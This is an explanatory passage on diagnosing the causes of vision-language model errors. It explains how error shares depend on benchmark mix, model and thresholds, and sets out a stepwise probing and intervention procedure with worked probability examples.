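The share of errors from each cause depends on the mix of questions as well as the model. Suppose coarse tokens cause 60% of a model's errors on small objects and 5% of its errors on large ones. Coarse tokens then cause 49% of its errors on a benchmark where 80% of the errors involve small objects, but only 10.5% on a benchmark where 10% do.

The share of errors due to each cause on one benchmark can be a very poor estimate for another. In LLaVA-1.5, Zhang found that the true answer ranked first at a middle layer in 74.5% of errors about whether an object is present, but in only 29.5% of errors on the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs. A bias toward "yes" in the middle layers may have inflated the first figure.

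The choice of questions can also exclude almost all errors from one cause. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, sorted 8,573 failures of 24 models, most of them released this year, on questions about what a picture or video implies. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something that isn't shown and 5% to reasoning. But before testing, they had discarded every question that a sharp close-up would make easy, and those are the questions where coarse tokens should matter most. Their "perception" category also covers any mistake about something visible, so it includes errors from both coarse tokens and failed readout.

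The causes in that benchmark varied greatly by type of question. Misjudged size or fit accounted for 62% of failures on questions about whether an action is feasible, while missed cues were the most common cause of failure on questions about what people think or intend. When four models could inspect the images with tools, failures from missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but failures from misread depth only fell from 102 to 101. Closer inspection would therefore look less useful on a benchmark with more questions about depth.

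The shares also depend on the model and on the researchers' thresholds. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested how nine VLMs respond to blank images. Qwen3-VL models almost always refused to answer, while Pixtral-12B usually made something up. The thresholds for classifying these responses worked on a second dataset only after the researchers adjusted them to its range of scores. The shares vary by model in text-only language models too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), failure to recall a stored fact accounts for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's factual errors, and for a larger share in stronger models.

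One error can also have two causes. Suppose a model calls a blue banana yellow because its visual tokens favor "blue" by 3 units while its expectation favors "yellow" by 4. Sharper tokens that favor "blue" by 5 would correct the answer, and so would weakening the expectation to 2. The error would therefore count as a resolution error in an experiment on resolution and as prior override in an experiment on expectations. If each study counts every error its remedy fixes, the shares can add up to more than 100%.

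### Classifying a single error

No single test can classify an error. For example, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that encoding strength hardly predicted whether an answer was right (AUROC 0.528 across 3,451 answers), though they pooled seven models with different scales.

Several tests in sequence could do better. The order matters, because the early steps remove errors that neither account tries to explain.

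| Step | Test | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the question with different wording and a different order of answers | If the answer keeps changing, it was close to a toss-up, and assigning a cause makes little sense |
| 2 | Check whether the model attends to the right object, including the part that matters | If not, the model failed to find the evidence |
| 3 | Ask about a large, sharp picture of the same object | If the answer is still wrong, the model may lack the distinction or the name |
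| 4 | Probe the original tokens for both the right answer and the model's answer | Stronger evidence for the right answer suggests a readout failure |
| 5 | Leave the visual tokens unchanged and boost attention to them or steer the answer position toward the probe's prediction | If this corrects the answer and a control doesn't, the tokens contained enough information |
| 6 | Replace only the object's tokens with tokens from a sharper view | If this works and step 5 doesn't, the original tokens were probably too coarse |
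| 7 | After a readout failure, weaken the expected answer without changing the visual tokens | A correction points to prior override, and no change points to retrieval failure |

A model that calls a distant egret a heron but names it correctly in a close-up has learned both the distinction and the name. The error fits the resolution account if a probe trained on equally small birds can't tell the two species apart and only sharper tokens correct the answer. It fits retrieval failure better if the probe identifies the egret and steering the model toward "egret" corrects the name.

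For a question about where egrets nest, another test is to put the bird's name in the question. The model should first name the bird without being given options, since choosing "egret" over "duck" is much easier than telling an egret from a heron.

Even then, the result is a probability. Suppose we start with even odds that the tokens contain the evidence, and the probe gives a positive result in 90% of cases where the evidence is present and 30% of cases where it isn't. A positive result raises the probability to 75%. Now suppose that boosting attention corrects 25% of errors with evidence and 12% of errors without it, roughly the rates that Veikherman and colleagues measured for their two groups. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, a correction would raise the probability to about 86%, and a failed correction would lower it only slightly, to about 72%.

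Outside researchers can't run steps 4 to 7 on models such as Claude and Gemini because the companies don't give them access to the models' internal states. They can still repeat the question, enlarge the object or change the expected answer, but enlarging the object alone can't show whether coarse visual tokens or failed readout caused the error.
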